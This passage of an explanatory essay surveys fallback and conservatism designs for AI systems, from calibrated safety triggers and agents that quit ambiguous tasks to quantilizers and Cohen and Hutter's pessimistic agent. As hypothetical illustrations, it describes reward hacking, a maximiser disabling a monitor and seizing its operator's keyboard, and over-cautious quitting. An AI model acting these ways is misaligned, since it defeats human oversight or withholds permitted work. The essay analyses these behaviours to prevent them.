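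The method also comes with a guarantee on misses, which conformal calibration usually can't give for lack of recorded disasters. Sinha and colleagues get around this by calibrating on perception faults, moments when the network's estimate is wrong by more than a set amount. A perception fault isn't yet a disaster. During calibration, a monitor with access to the true position triggers the fallback as soon as a fault occurs, so engineers can collect faults without crashing anything. With m recorded faults and a chosen tolerance δ, the chance that the system ever leaves its safe limits during a run is at most

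δ + 1/(m + 1) + a term for how far conditions have changed since calibration.

With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.04, the first two terms add up to 5%. The third term is zero if the mix of conditions matches that in calibration. Otherwise, estimating it usefully requires further assumptions. The proof also requires reliable fallback sensors, known limits on disturbances and a correct model of how the machine moves.

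Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. The aircraft could not resume taxiing after a stop, because the guarantee doesn't cover switching back to normal operation.

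Someone still has to identify the recovery sets. An engineer can mark out a runway in advance, but not every safe landing place in a city. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, point out that a sensible-sounding instruction such as "land in a parking lot" can send a drone into a crowd. Their system, FORTRESS, uses a model that processes both images and text to look for fallback sites, such as empty flat roofs, during normal flight. This takes several seconds per image, too slow for an emergency, so the drone stores the locations in advance. The model sometimes proposes sites near people or cars.

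FORTRESS therefore adds a second check. A language model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature", and the system compares descriptions of each place with that list. This lets it recognize a person on a ladder as a danger, but not a ladder alone, without having seen an accident. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the check reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. The score depended on which model turned the descriptions into numbers, and fell to 0.73 and 0.66 with two others. Asking OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini directly was slower but scored 0.85 and 0.87.

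The EU AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, and it names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make such a system robust. These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### A cautious routine that can do the job

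The fallback for an electricity network has to keep the network running, because customers still draw power if the controller stops. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* uses a conventional optimiser as the fallback. At each step, it solves a simplified model of the network to find the cheapest settings for generators, batteries and transformers that keep voltages and line loads within their limits. It optimises one period at a time, so it can't plan to save battery power for the evening.

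The study collects situations in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference policy. The trigger misses such a situation when the controller's uncertainty falls below the threshold, so the study sets the threshold to limit misses to a small, tolerated share of these situations. In simulation, with a 10% tolerance, 75.8% of held-out test episodes went to the fallback, which removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost and 90.7% of the shortfall in reward. With the 20% tolerance mentioned earlier, 61.5% of episodes went to the fallback, which removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

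The last 14.3 percentage points of fallback use therefore added only 6 points of improvement, which suggests that the trigger was sending the worst episodes to the optimiser first. A separate test supports this. The uncertainty signal had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the size of the reward shortfall, while four standard novelty scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, had slightly negative correlations. Those scores detected unfamiliar episodes nearly as well as the uncertainty signal did, but they did not predict which of those episodes would go badly.

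Even with a fallback this good, the study uses a learned controller, mainly because a neural network picks its settings faster than the optimiser can solve for them. The optimiser also depends on accurate sensor readings. In some of the test scenarios, an attacker falsifies sensor data, and an optimiser that receives the same false data as the learned controller will plan for the wrong situation. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by allowing the fallback to use only sensors that the fault can't affect.

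### Letting an agent quit

Software agents built on language models can often stop in the middle of a job, since an unsent email or unmade payment usually does little harm. But they tend to carry on. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether an instruction could change this.

Researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Another language model simulated the tools, so no real money moved. In each task the user meant well but left out something important. For example, one user asked the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two. The agents worked under one of three sets of instructions. The first was the standard set, the second added a sentence saying that they could quit at any time, and the third said that they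 must quit in certain cases, such as when they could not rule out harm from any available action.

In the Bitcoin task, an agent with the standard instructions sent the money to the first address. An agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway, reasoning that being helpful meant finishing the task. The agent with the strict instruction stopped and asked which address to use.

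A language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The strict instruction raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, standard → strict | Helpfulness, standard → strict | Tasks quit under strict instruction |
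|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

The overall average somewhat understates the loss in helpfulness. Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Five of the six open models quit in under 9% of tasks, and their helpfulness rose slightly, which makes the average drop across all models smaller.

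The scoring also favours quitting. An agent gets the full 3 points for safety if it takes no risky action, so one that gives up immediately has a perfect safety score. The helpfulness score is the check on this, but the tasks were all ambiguous and most models started with a helpfulness score of about 1 out of 3, so quitting could not lower it much. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test how often the strict instruction makes an agent abandon an ordinary, harmless task, which is probably the more important number for anyone deploying such an agent. They also consider quitting a crude response and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping.

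The results show that giving an agent the option to stop isn't enough. GPT-5 stopped in under 1% of tasks when the instructions merely allowed it. If a designer adds a fallback but lets the agent decide when to use it, the agent may almost never use it.

### Stopping a training run, or optimising less hard

The remaining fallbacks reduce the pressure on the proxy instead of stopping the system. During training, developers can end the run early. If the share of suspicious answers starts to climb, as it did in the experiments by Miao and colleagues, developers can go back to an earlier version of the model.

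It is hard to know where to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models that write several answers and return the one with the highest proxy score. As selection becomes stricter, the true reward can follow one of four patterns: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the rise-then-fall case, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Stopping at the first sign of decline would be right in that case, but it would be a mistake if the reward was about to recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. As optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. With a different proxy, the true reward falls from the start, so it is best not to optimise at all.

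A system can also be designed to optimise mildly from the outset. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk. It needs a trusted distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some source of behaviour that people already accept, such as a competent human worker. It then works as follows:

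1. Rank all the actions by their proxy score.
2. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the probability in D.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its probability in D.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted source. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximiser limited to actions the source might take.

The safety argument takes three lines. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under D, so to make their probabilities add up to 1 it has to divide each by q. It gives every other action a probability of zero, and may keep only part of the probability of an action on the boundary. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, then for every action

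Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D.

For q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted source. If the trusted source is a human worker who would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000, and this limit holds even if nobody has specified in advance what the disaster is.

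To see what the bound means in the bleach example, suppose that on any night a person doing the robot's job would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of pouring the bleach down the drain, and would otherwise mop the way the robot's records show.

| Policy | Chance of the drain each night | Average proxy score | Average value to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 0.01% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
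| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 10% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Hard maximiser | 100% | 40 | −20 |

At q = 0.1 the robot mops the whole floor almost every night, which is more than twice as valuable as imitation. Lowering q further raises the proxy score but lowers the real value, and at q = 0.001 the robot is no better than the worker it started from. The designers can't see the last column, so they can use the bound to work out how bad a choice of q could be, but not which q is best.

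Language models already use a similar method. If a model drafts n answers and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that it returns a given bad answer is at most n times that answer's probability in a single draft, because the answer has to be among the drafts to be chosen. Picking the best of 100 drafts therefore has the same worst-case factor, 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes this selection more careful by combining the proxy score with a measure of how unfamiliar each answer is. A mixture of the two scores usually did better than either alone. This is a softer version of a trigger, because an unfamiliar answer needs a higher proxy score to be chosen but doesn't stop the system.

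*When to use quantilization* explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy chooses some action 500 times as often as the trusted source does. If all the hidden harm lies in that action, the expected harm is 500 times what it would be under the trusted source. The only protection is to limit this ratio for every action, and a quantilizer gets the highest proxy score that such a limit allows. Adding a penalty for unusual actions to the proxy doesn't limit the ratio, because the system will still choose whichever single action has the best total score.

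### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The bound assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitation is the only strategy that does. The trusted source might do great harm on some days and great good on others, with an acceptable average, and the quantilizer might select only the actions from the harmful days.

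Repeated decisions are another weakness of quantilizers, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions in a row, each bad choice can be up to ten times as likely as under the trusted source, so a sequence of ten bad choices can be up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole plan avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a reasonably fast algorithm for a multi-step version of the problem.

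Carey also ran one of the few experiments on quantilizers, using human demonstrations of three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forwards. In another, a pinball player can run up its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games. Quantilizers did better, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. The agents had to learn the demonstrators' behaviour from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, and errors in learning it may have mattered more than the choice of q.

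*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a more basic objection, that a quantilizer is dangerous to the same extent that it is more capable than the source it copies. It also needs many samples, about 100 on average to find an action in the top 1%. The bleach table suggests that the first objection is too strong, because a moderate q brought most of the available benefit at a small risk. But this worked only because the best honest option, mopping the whole floor, was already fairly common. If a task needs something that no human would think of, D gives it almost no probability, and a quantilizer will find it only with a q so small that the bound is useless.

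### Acting on every goal that still fits

A quantilizer keeps a proxy that may be wrong and limits how hard the system pursues it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the system should instead consider all the goals that its training leaves open and act conservatively across them. In one of his examples, an agent that has learned to go through a maze to a red door is put in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training fits "reach the door" and "reach the red thing" equally well. The agent can visit both, which satisfies either goal, and if it can ask which one its designers meant, it should be willing to give something up for the answer.

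Doing this well takes more than averaging. In the bleach example, three possible goals fit the robot's records of mopping perfectly:

| Possible goal | Mop the whole floor | Pour the bleach down the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Use bleach | 4 | 40 |
| Clean the floor | 4 | 0 |
| Clean the floor without waste | 4 | −20 |

If the robot averages its scores under the three goals with equal weight, mopping gets 4 and pouring the bleach down the drain gets 6.7. It still pours the bleach away, because that action scores so high under one goal. Armstrong's approach therefore puts the goals on a common scale first. If doing nothing counts as 0 and the best available action as 1 under each goal, mopping averages 0.7 and the drain averages −1.3, so the robot mops. Armstrong also argues that the system should allow for diminishing returns, so that a huge amount of one thing can't outweigh everything else.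 And the true goal has to be among the candidates, since a plan that suits every goal on the list can still violate one that nobody included.

For side effects, Armstrong suggests that a system could learn what people want from what normally happens. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* gives two examples that a simple rule against interfering would not distinguish. The agent should leave a plate of sushi alone as it moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, but it should pick up a vase before it reaches the end of a belt and smashes. By watching many similar scenes, the agent could learn that customers usually eat the sushi they order and that people rarely leave valuable vases on moving belts.

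Armstrong expects the first agents of this type to be far too cautious, and sometimes harmful as a result. A surgical system that learned to keep everything typical might hurt its patients after a painless operation, because patients are normally in pain after surgery. He plans to build the overcautious agent first and then loosen it step by step, keeping as much of its avoidance of side effects as possible.

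## Can an agent be built that never does anything unprecedented?

Armstrong's approach depends on working out which goals an agent's training leaves open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows one way to calculate this. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps made of dirt, grass and targets. The robot then comes across lava, which she never considered, so the value her reward assigns to it is accidental.

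The method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. A candidate for her true goal is credible if a robot following her reward on the original maps would also score well under that candidate. Those maps had no lava, so candidates that reward lava, ignore it or punish it all explain her choice of reward equally well. The robot should end up fairly sure how Alice values grass but very unsure how she values lava.

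Being unsure doesn't keep the robot away. Suppose each step costs 0.1, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava tile, and a detour takes 8 steps. Suppose also that three values for the lava tile are equally likely (these numbers are invented):

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10.4 | −0.4 | 9.6 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
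| Detour | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives across the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out and the direct route is shorter. In general, planning for the average over many candidate rewards gives the same plan as using their mean as the reward, so the uncertainty has no effect. To make the uncertainty affect the plan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst candidate, which sends it on the detour.

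They tested this on simulated grid maps, with no lava in training and about 5% lava in testing. When the robot had a separate input for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did well with 50 noisy measurements per tile and no lava input. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every tile into dirt, grass or target.

Worst-case planning has two drawbacks that come up again in more ambitious designs. First, it makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Second, the robot's behaviour depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If the designers give standing still a score of 0 under every candidate reward function, the robot moves only if moving is better under all of them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, using the robot's average behaviour on the training maps as the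 zero point worked best.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

Alice's robot knows the map and what its own movements do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extends worst-case planning to an agent that is unsure how the world works as well as what earns reward. The agent has a single life with no resets, and it may never see the same situation twice. Most earlier worst-case methods needed a roughly accurate model of every state. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent can get such a model only by exploring, which includes entering the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

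The agent has a long, possibly infinite, list of world-models. Each one takes the history so far and a proposed action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. A model ν starts with a prior weight w(ν). After a history h, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior weight w(ν | h), which grows if the model predicted the history better than the other models. The value of a policy in a model is the total reward the model predicts for it, scaled to between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less.

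At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps them, from the top down, until their total weight exceeds a set number β between 0 and 1.
2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of the kept models, and picks the policy for which this worst-case value is highest. Call that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world.
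4. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of its chosen policy.

The number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose it has three models and two possible plans, one familiar and one novel:

| | Model A (weight 0.90) | Model B (0.07) | Model C (0.03) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
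| Familiar plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Novel plan | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and chooses the novel plan. An agent with β = 0.85 considers only model A, because that model's weight of 0.90 already exceeds 0.85. The worst case for the novel plan is 0.9, so this agent chooses it too. An agent with β = 0.95 has to add model B, which brings the total weight to 0.97. The worst case for the novel plan falls to 0, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

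With β = 0.85, the agent takes more risk than its name suggests, because it ignores a 10% chance of getting nothing that the ordinary maximiser counts. Pessimism of this kind protects only against disasters predicted by models in the kept set. If only model C had predicted disaster, β would have had to be at least 0.97 for the set to include it.

The agent with β = 0.95 may still learn whether the novel plan works by deferring to the mentor. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would choose the novel plan, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter suggest. The agent draws model A 90% of the time, which makes X equal to 0.9. That exceeds Y + Z if Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. So the agent defers on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of such steps, giving the mentor chances to try the plan that the agent never tries itself.

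This is a built-in trigger. The worst-case value Y serves as an anomaly signal, with Y = 0 as the threshold.

### What counts as an event

Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is about events that have never happened before. They define an event E as a set of possible histories that each end with an action. E happens at step t if the history up to and including the action at step t belongs to the set. For the cleaning robot, the event "the bleach goes down the drain" is the set of all histories that end with the robot pouring it there.

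The definition covers much larger events. Michael Cohen (2020), who announced the design in a forum post with the same title as the paper, gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Nobody has to write a formal test for such an event, as long as a program exists that could check any history for it within time and memory limits that the designers choose in advance.

An event happens when the agent acts, even if the harm comes later. Taking an action that will probably start a fire next week is also an event, so the theorem can cover delayed harm. But identifying such an action requires a forecast, and a program that does this may be longer or slower than one that detects a fire.

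### The theorem and its proof

Let μ be the true world-model, the one that correctly describes the agent's environment. For any event E that a program can check within the limits, the theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

that the agent, over its whole life, never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor's action causes it. The number c_E depends on how hard the event is to describe, and the first step of the proof defines it.

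1. **Build a twin of the truth.** The twin, μ_E, makes exactly the same predictions as μ until E happens, and after that it predicts a reward of zero forever. A program for the twin needs only the program for μ and a test for E. If the test runs within the limits, the twin is on the agent's list and has some prior weight. Let c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), the twin's prior weight as a fraction of the truth's.

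2. **Experience cannot separate the two.** Until E happens, both models give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and w(μ_E | h) = c_E · w(μ | h) for as long as E has not happened.

3. **A pessimistic enough agent keeps the twin.** The kept models weigh more than β, so all the others together weigh less than 1 − β. If the twin weighs more than 1 − β on its own, it can't be among the others.

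4. **An agent that keeps the twin avoids E.** Any policy whose next action causes E earns nothing in the twin's world, so its worst-case value is 0. If some other policy has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers that one. If none does, then Y = 0 and the mentor chooses.

5. **The truth rarely loses much weight.** The argument works as long as c_E · w(μ | h) stays above 1 − β, but an unlucky run of observations can make the true model look wrong. Cohen and Hutter show that 1/w(μ | h) is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current one. A martingale that is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. So the truth has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c. Setting c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound.

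A coin example shows why the last step works. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent gives equal weight to the true model and to a rival in which heads comes up 80% of the time. The true model's weight, w, starts at 0.5, so 1/w is 2. If the coin lands heads, w falls to 0.385 and 1/w rises to 2.6. If it lands tails, w rises to 0.714 and 1/w falls to 1.4. The average of 1/w after the flip is still 2, just as a gambler's money stays the same on average in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 can't have more than a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, because otherwise a plan to stop at £100 would make a profit on average.

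The theorem is stronger than it first appears, because the bad luck in step 5 concerns only the true model, not E. In any life in which the true model keeps enough weight, the agent therefore avoids every event with a large enough c_E. Designers don't need to make a separate allowance for each disaster or to know which disasters are covered.

Ordinary experience can't refute the twin, because the twin predicts everything correctly except what follows E. But if the mentor causes E and the reward stays above zero, the twin's prediction is false, its weight drops to zero, and the agent's caution about E can end.

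A sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never takes an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking, provided a program within the limits can recognise such actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a related idea to systems trained with a penalty for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. According to the paper, an ordinary imitation excludes only actions it predicts with confidence that the person would never take, while a pessimistic one also excludes actions the person might never take.

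The other result is that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent. A hard maximiser might disable a monitor to earn more afterwards. If nobody has ever disabled the monitor, the pessimist's worst-case forecast after disabling it is zero, so it has nothing to gain. As with the main theorem, this holds only if the event is simple enough for the chosen β.

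### How close to 1 does β have to be?

The bound is demanding. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and c_E = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. To keep the risk of failure at 1%, the designers need

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

so β has to be about 0.9999999. The agent has to take seriously models that together hold one ten-millionth of its belief.

The value of c_E depends on the prior. A common choice in this kind of theory halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program. In that case c_E is roughly 2 to the power of minus the number of bits that the test for E adds to the program for μ, and β has to get closer to 1 very quickly as events become more complicated:

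| Bits added by the test for E | c_E | 1 − β needed if w(μ) = 0.01 | 1 − β needed if w(μ) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the mentor controls the agent for a while at the start, the true model gains weight, and the posterior at the end of that period can serve as the new prior. Raising w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5 allows 1 − β to be 50 times larger. The remedy can gain at most a factor of 100 here, because w(μ) can't exceed 1. The number of bits matters much more than this change in the prior.

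A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. A test for "everyone is probably about to be dead" would surely need more, even if it could reuse parts of a world-model that already represents people. So for the disasters that matter most, the theorem probably requires a β so close to 1 that no real system could distinguish the two.

The bound gives a level of pessimism that is enough for safety, but a less pessimistic agent might still be safe, because models other than the twin can also predict trouble. Some of them may have much more weight than the twin.

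### Does it still get anything done?

An agent that always deferred to its mentor would satisfy the safety theorem but achieve nothing by itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove two performance results that hold with probability 1. In the long run, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers at a given step tends to zero.

The proof relies on every kept model eventually predicting correctly what will happen if the agent goes on behaving as it does. The models can still disagree about things nobody tries, which is how the zero-reward twin survives. If the mentor's policy kept looking clearly better than the agent's own, X would often exceed Y + Z, and the agent would keep deferring. It would then see what the mentor's policy leads to, and all its kept models would come to predict those results correctly, so the worst-case value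 of the mentor's policy would be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, its own policy would have to be at least as good.

These results describe what happens in the limit, without specifying how long it takes. The probability that the agent asks can also tend to zero so slowly that it never stops asking altogether. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would ask infinitely many times. Cohen and Hutter explain that the reward an agent loses while learning can't be bounded in fully general environments, because they can contain traps, which are states the agent can't recover from whatever it does later.

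The agent can also do better than its mentor. In a simple example with two actions, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whereas an agent that only imitated the mentor would choose heads half the time.

The example shows that even an extremely pessimistic agent can be distinguished from its mentor. An observer could watch the actions and test whether they come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% confident that the coin was biased. If the pessimistic agent made most of the choices, the observer would be certain to reach that level of confidence eventually.

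But "the observer becomes 99% certain" is also a fairly simple event, so according to the main theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it. Both results can be true only if the mentor usually makes the last flip. The agent's choices push the count of heads towards the 99% threshold, and then the mentor, still flipping a fair coin, crosses it. The theorem makes the agent unlikely to take the final step towards an unprecedented event, but the agent can still make that event much more likely than it would have been under the mentor alone.

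### What the guarantee assumes

Given the coin example, the assumption that the mentor is safe has to mean that it avoids disaster from whatever position the agent leaves it in, not only when it has been in charge from the beginning. A caretaker who would never flood an office when working alone might do so by turning on a tap if the robot had spent the evening blocking the drains for some harmless reason.

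In another respect, the mentor's job is easier than ordinary supervision. A supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise them, but the mentor only has to choose safe actions when asked. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would be very unlikely to stumble into it themselves.

The proof also assumes that the true world-model is on the agent's list. If it isn't, the twin has no true model to copy, and the kept models may never become accurate. Cohen and Hutter note that a list of all computable models would be long enough to make this assumption harmless. But the safety theorem uses a list with limits on time and memory, so the designers have to set those limits high enough to include the true world-model.

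The performance results also rely on a minor assumption that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some small positive number. This ensures that the condition Y = 0 arises only finitely many times. If operators gave a reward of zero, these results would fail, but the safety theorem would still hold.

The most serious assumption is unlimited computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for an approximate version of the agent, which plans by examining every possible future up to some horizon. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, and the agent has to estimate values to within 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even if only four combinations of action, observation and reward were possible at each step, the agent would have to evaluate 4⁴⁵⁹, or about 10²⁷⁶, futures under every model in its kept set.

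### Would a safe pessimist defer all the time?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020. He doubts that any method that ignores what people value can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. If designers set β high enough to be confident of safety, the agent might always defer to its mentor and be useless. Shah does think people underrate the point that avoiding catastrophe may only require AI systems not to do extreme things in new situations, and he sees risk aversion as one way to get such systems.

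The proof that deferring becomes rare doesn't rule this out, because it holds for a fixed β as time goes to infinity, while a real agent has a limited life. Cohen accepts that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and the theory sets no limit on how many.

The wait could be long because reaching a particular step counts as an event. For example, every action available at the ten-thousandth step causes the event "the ten-thousandth step has arrived." If the kept set includes a model in which reward stops at step 10,000, every policy has a worst-case value of zero at that step, and the agent has to defer. A normal reward at that step refutes the model, but others like it remain for later steps. With β at 0.9999999, the kept set could include a great many of them.

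Demonstrations have the same limitation. If the mentor mops the new meeting room and nothing bad happens, this refutes the model in which reward stops the first time anyone mops there, but not the one in which it stops the second time. That model takes only a few more bits to describe. A very pessimistic robot might need to watch the mentor mop the room many times before doing it alone.

Cohen himself wrote that he wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety, and that it might never become much better than a human. But he also thinks a much lower β might prevent the worst outcomes in practice.

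His argument involves an advanced agent running on a computer in Oxford, where an operator types in its rewards. Two models explain the rewards equally well. In one, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In the other, it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary maximiser that gives enough weight to the second model has a reason to seize the keyboard and everything that threatens its control of the keyboard. A pessimist that keeps both models has to judge that plan by the worse forecast, which comes from the first model because the operators would be very unhappy. Both models are natural explanations of the same data, so each may have substantial weight, and a moderate β would be enough to keep both.

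The case for the agent's usefulness is similarly informal. Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have observed. If so, an agent with β = 0.99 could outperform a human mentor by exploiting those patterns.

But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent with β = 0.99. Even if the true model had nearly all the weight at the start, the lower bound on the probability of safety would be zero or less for any event whose test adds seven bits or more. The argument that the agent is useful and the proof that it is safe therefore apply to very different levels of pessimism. Only the keyboard argument connects them, and it depends on the benign model having enough weight, which nobody has shown for a real system. Cohen and Hutter say they don't claim to have settled the matter.

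One way to find out would be to build an approximation. Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst model with an adversary that looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan goes badly. A public code repository, j-bernardi's *Pessimistic Agents*, uses a cruder method, in which the agent estimates a range of possible values for each action and uses a low estimate to choose what to do. The repository lists a working version for small problems with a finite number of states, but the faithful version of the Bayesian agent is on hold.

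Any approximation needs good uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get, as the overconfident models described earlier show. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) argues that pessimism is a viable way to build safe agents but needs more efficient methods for measuring uncertainty. He developed one such method for standard prediction problems, but not for a full pessimistic agent. In later theoretical work, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) present a simpler successor to the pessimistic agent, with a safety bound that doesn't depend on how complex the environment is.

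## Can the agent's own forecast of disaster serve as the trigger?

The pessimistic agent avoids new things by planning for the worst model it still considers plausible. Ebtekar and Cohen's successor to it, Golden Handcuffs (April 2026), instead plans for the average over all its models. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent start out believing that a reward of −L could occur, where L is a large number such as 999. This belief makes it cautious.

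Each good reward is evidence against the models that predicted disaster at that point. After a thousand nights of mopping, the cleaning robot has strong reasons to expect good rewards from more mopping, but it has learned nothing about pouring bleach down the drain. Like the zero-reward twin in the 2020 design, a model in which pouring the bleach makes the reward −999 forever has predicted everything so far as well as the true model has.

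A more intelligent agent would have the same doubt. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous afterwards. If the condition held throughout training, a system trained on safe responses was also trained on saferous ones, and the training data fit both equally well. The Golden Handcuffs agent has this doubt about its own future and uses it as a trigger.

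### From a forecast to a trigger

The anomaly signal is the agent's forecast of its own value, an average of future rewards in which later ones count for less. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the reward becoming −L now and staying there. Even if everything else goes perfectly,

value ≤ 1 × (1 − p) + (−L) × p = 1 − (L + 1)p.

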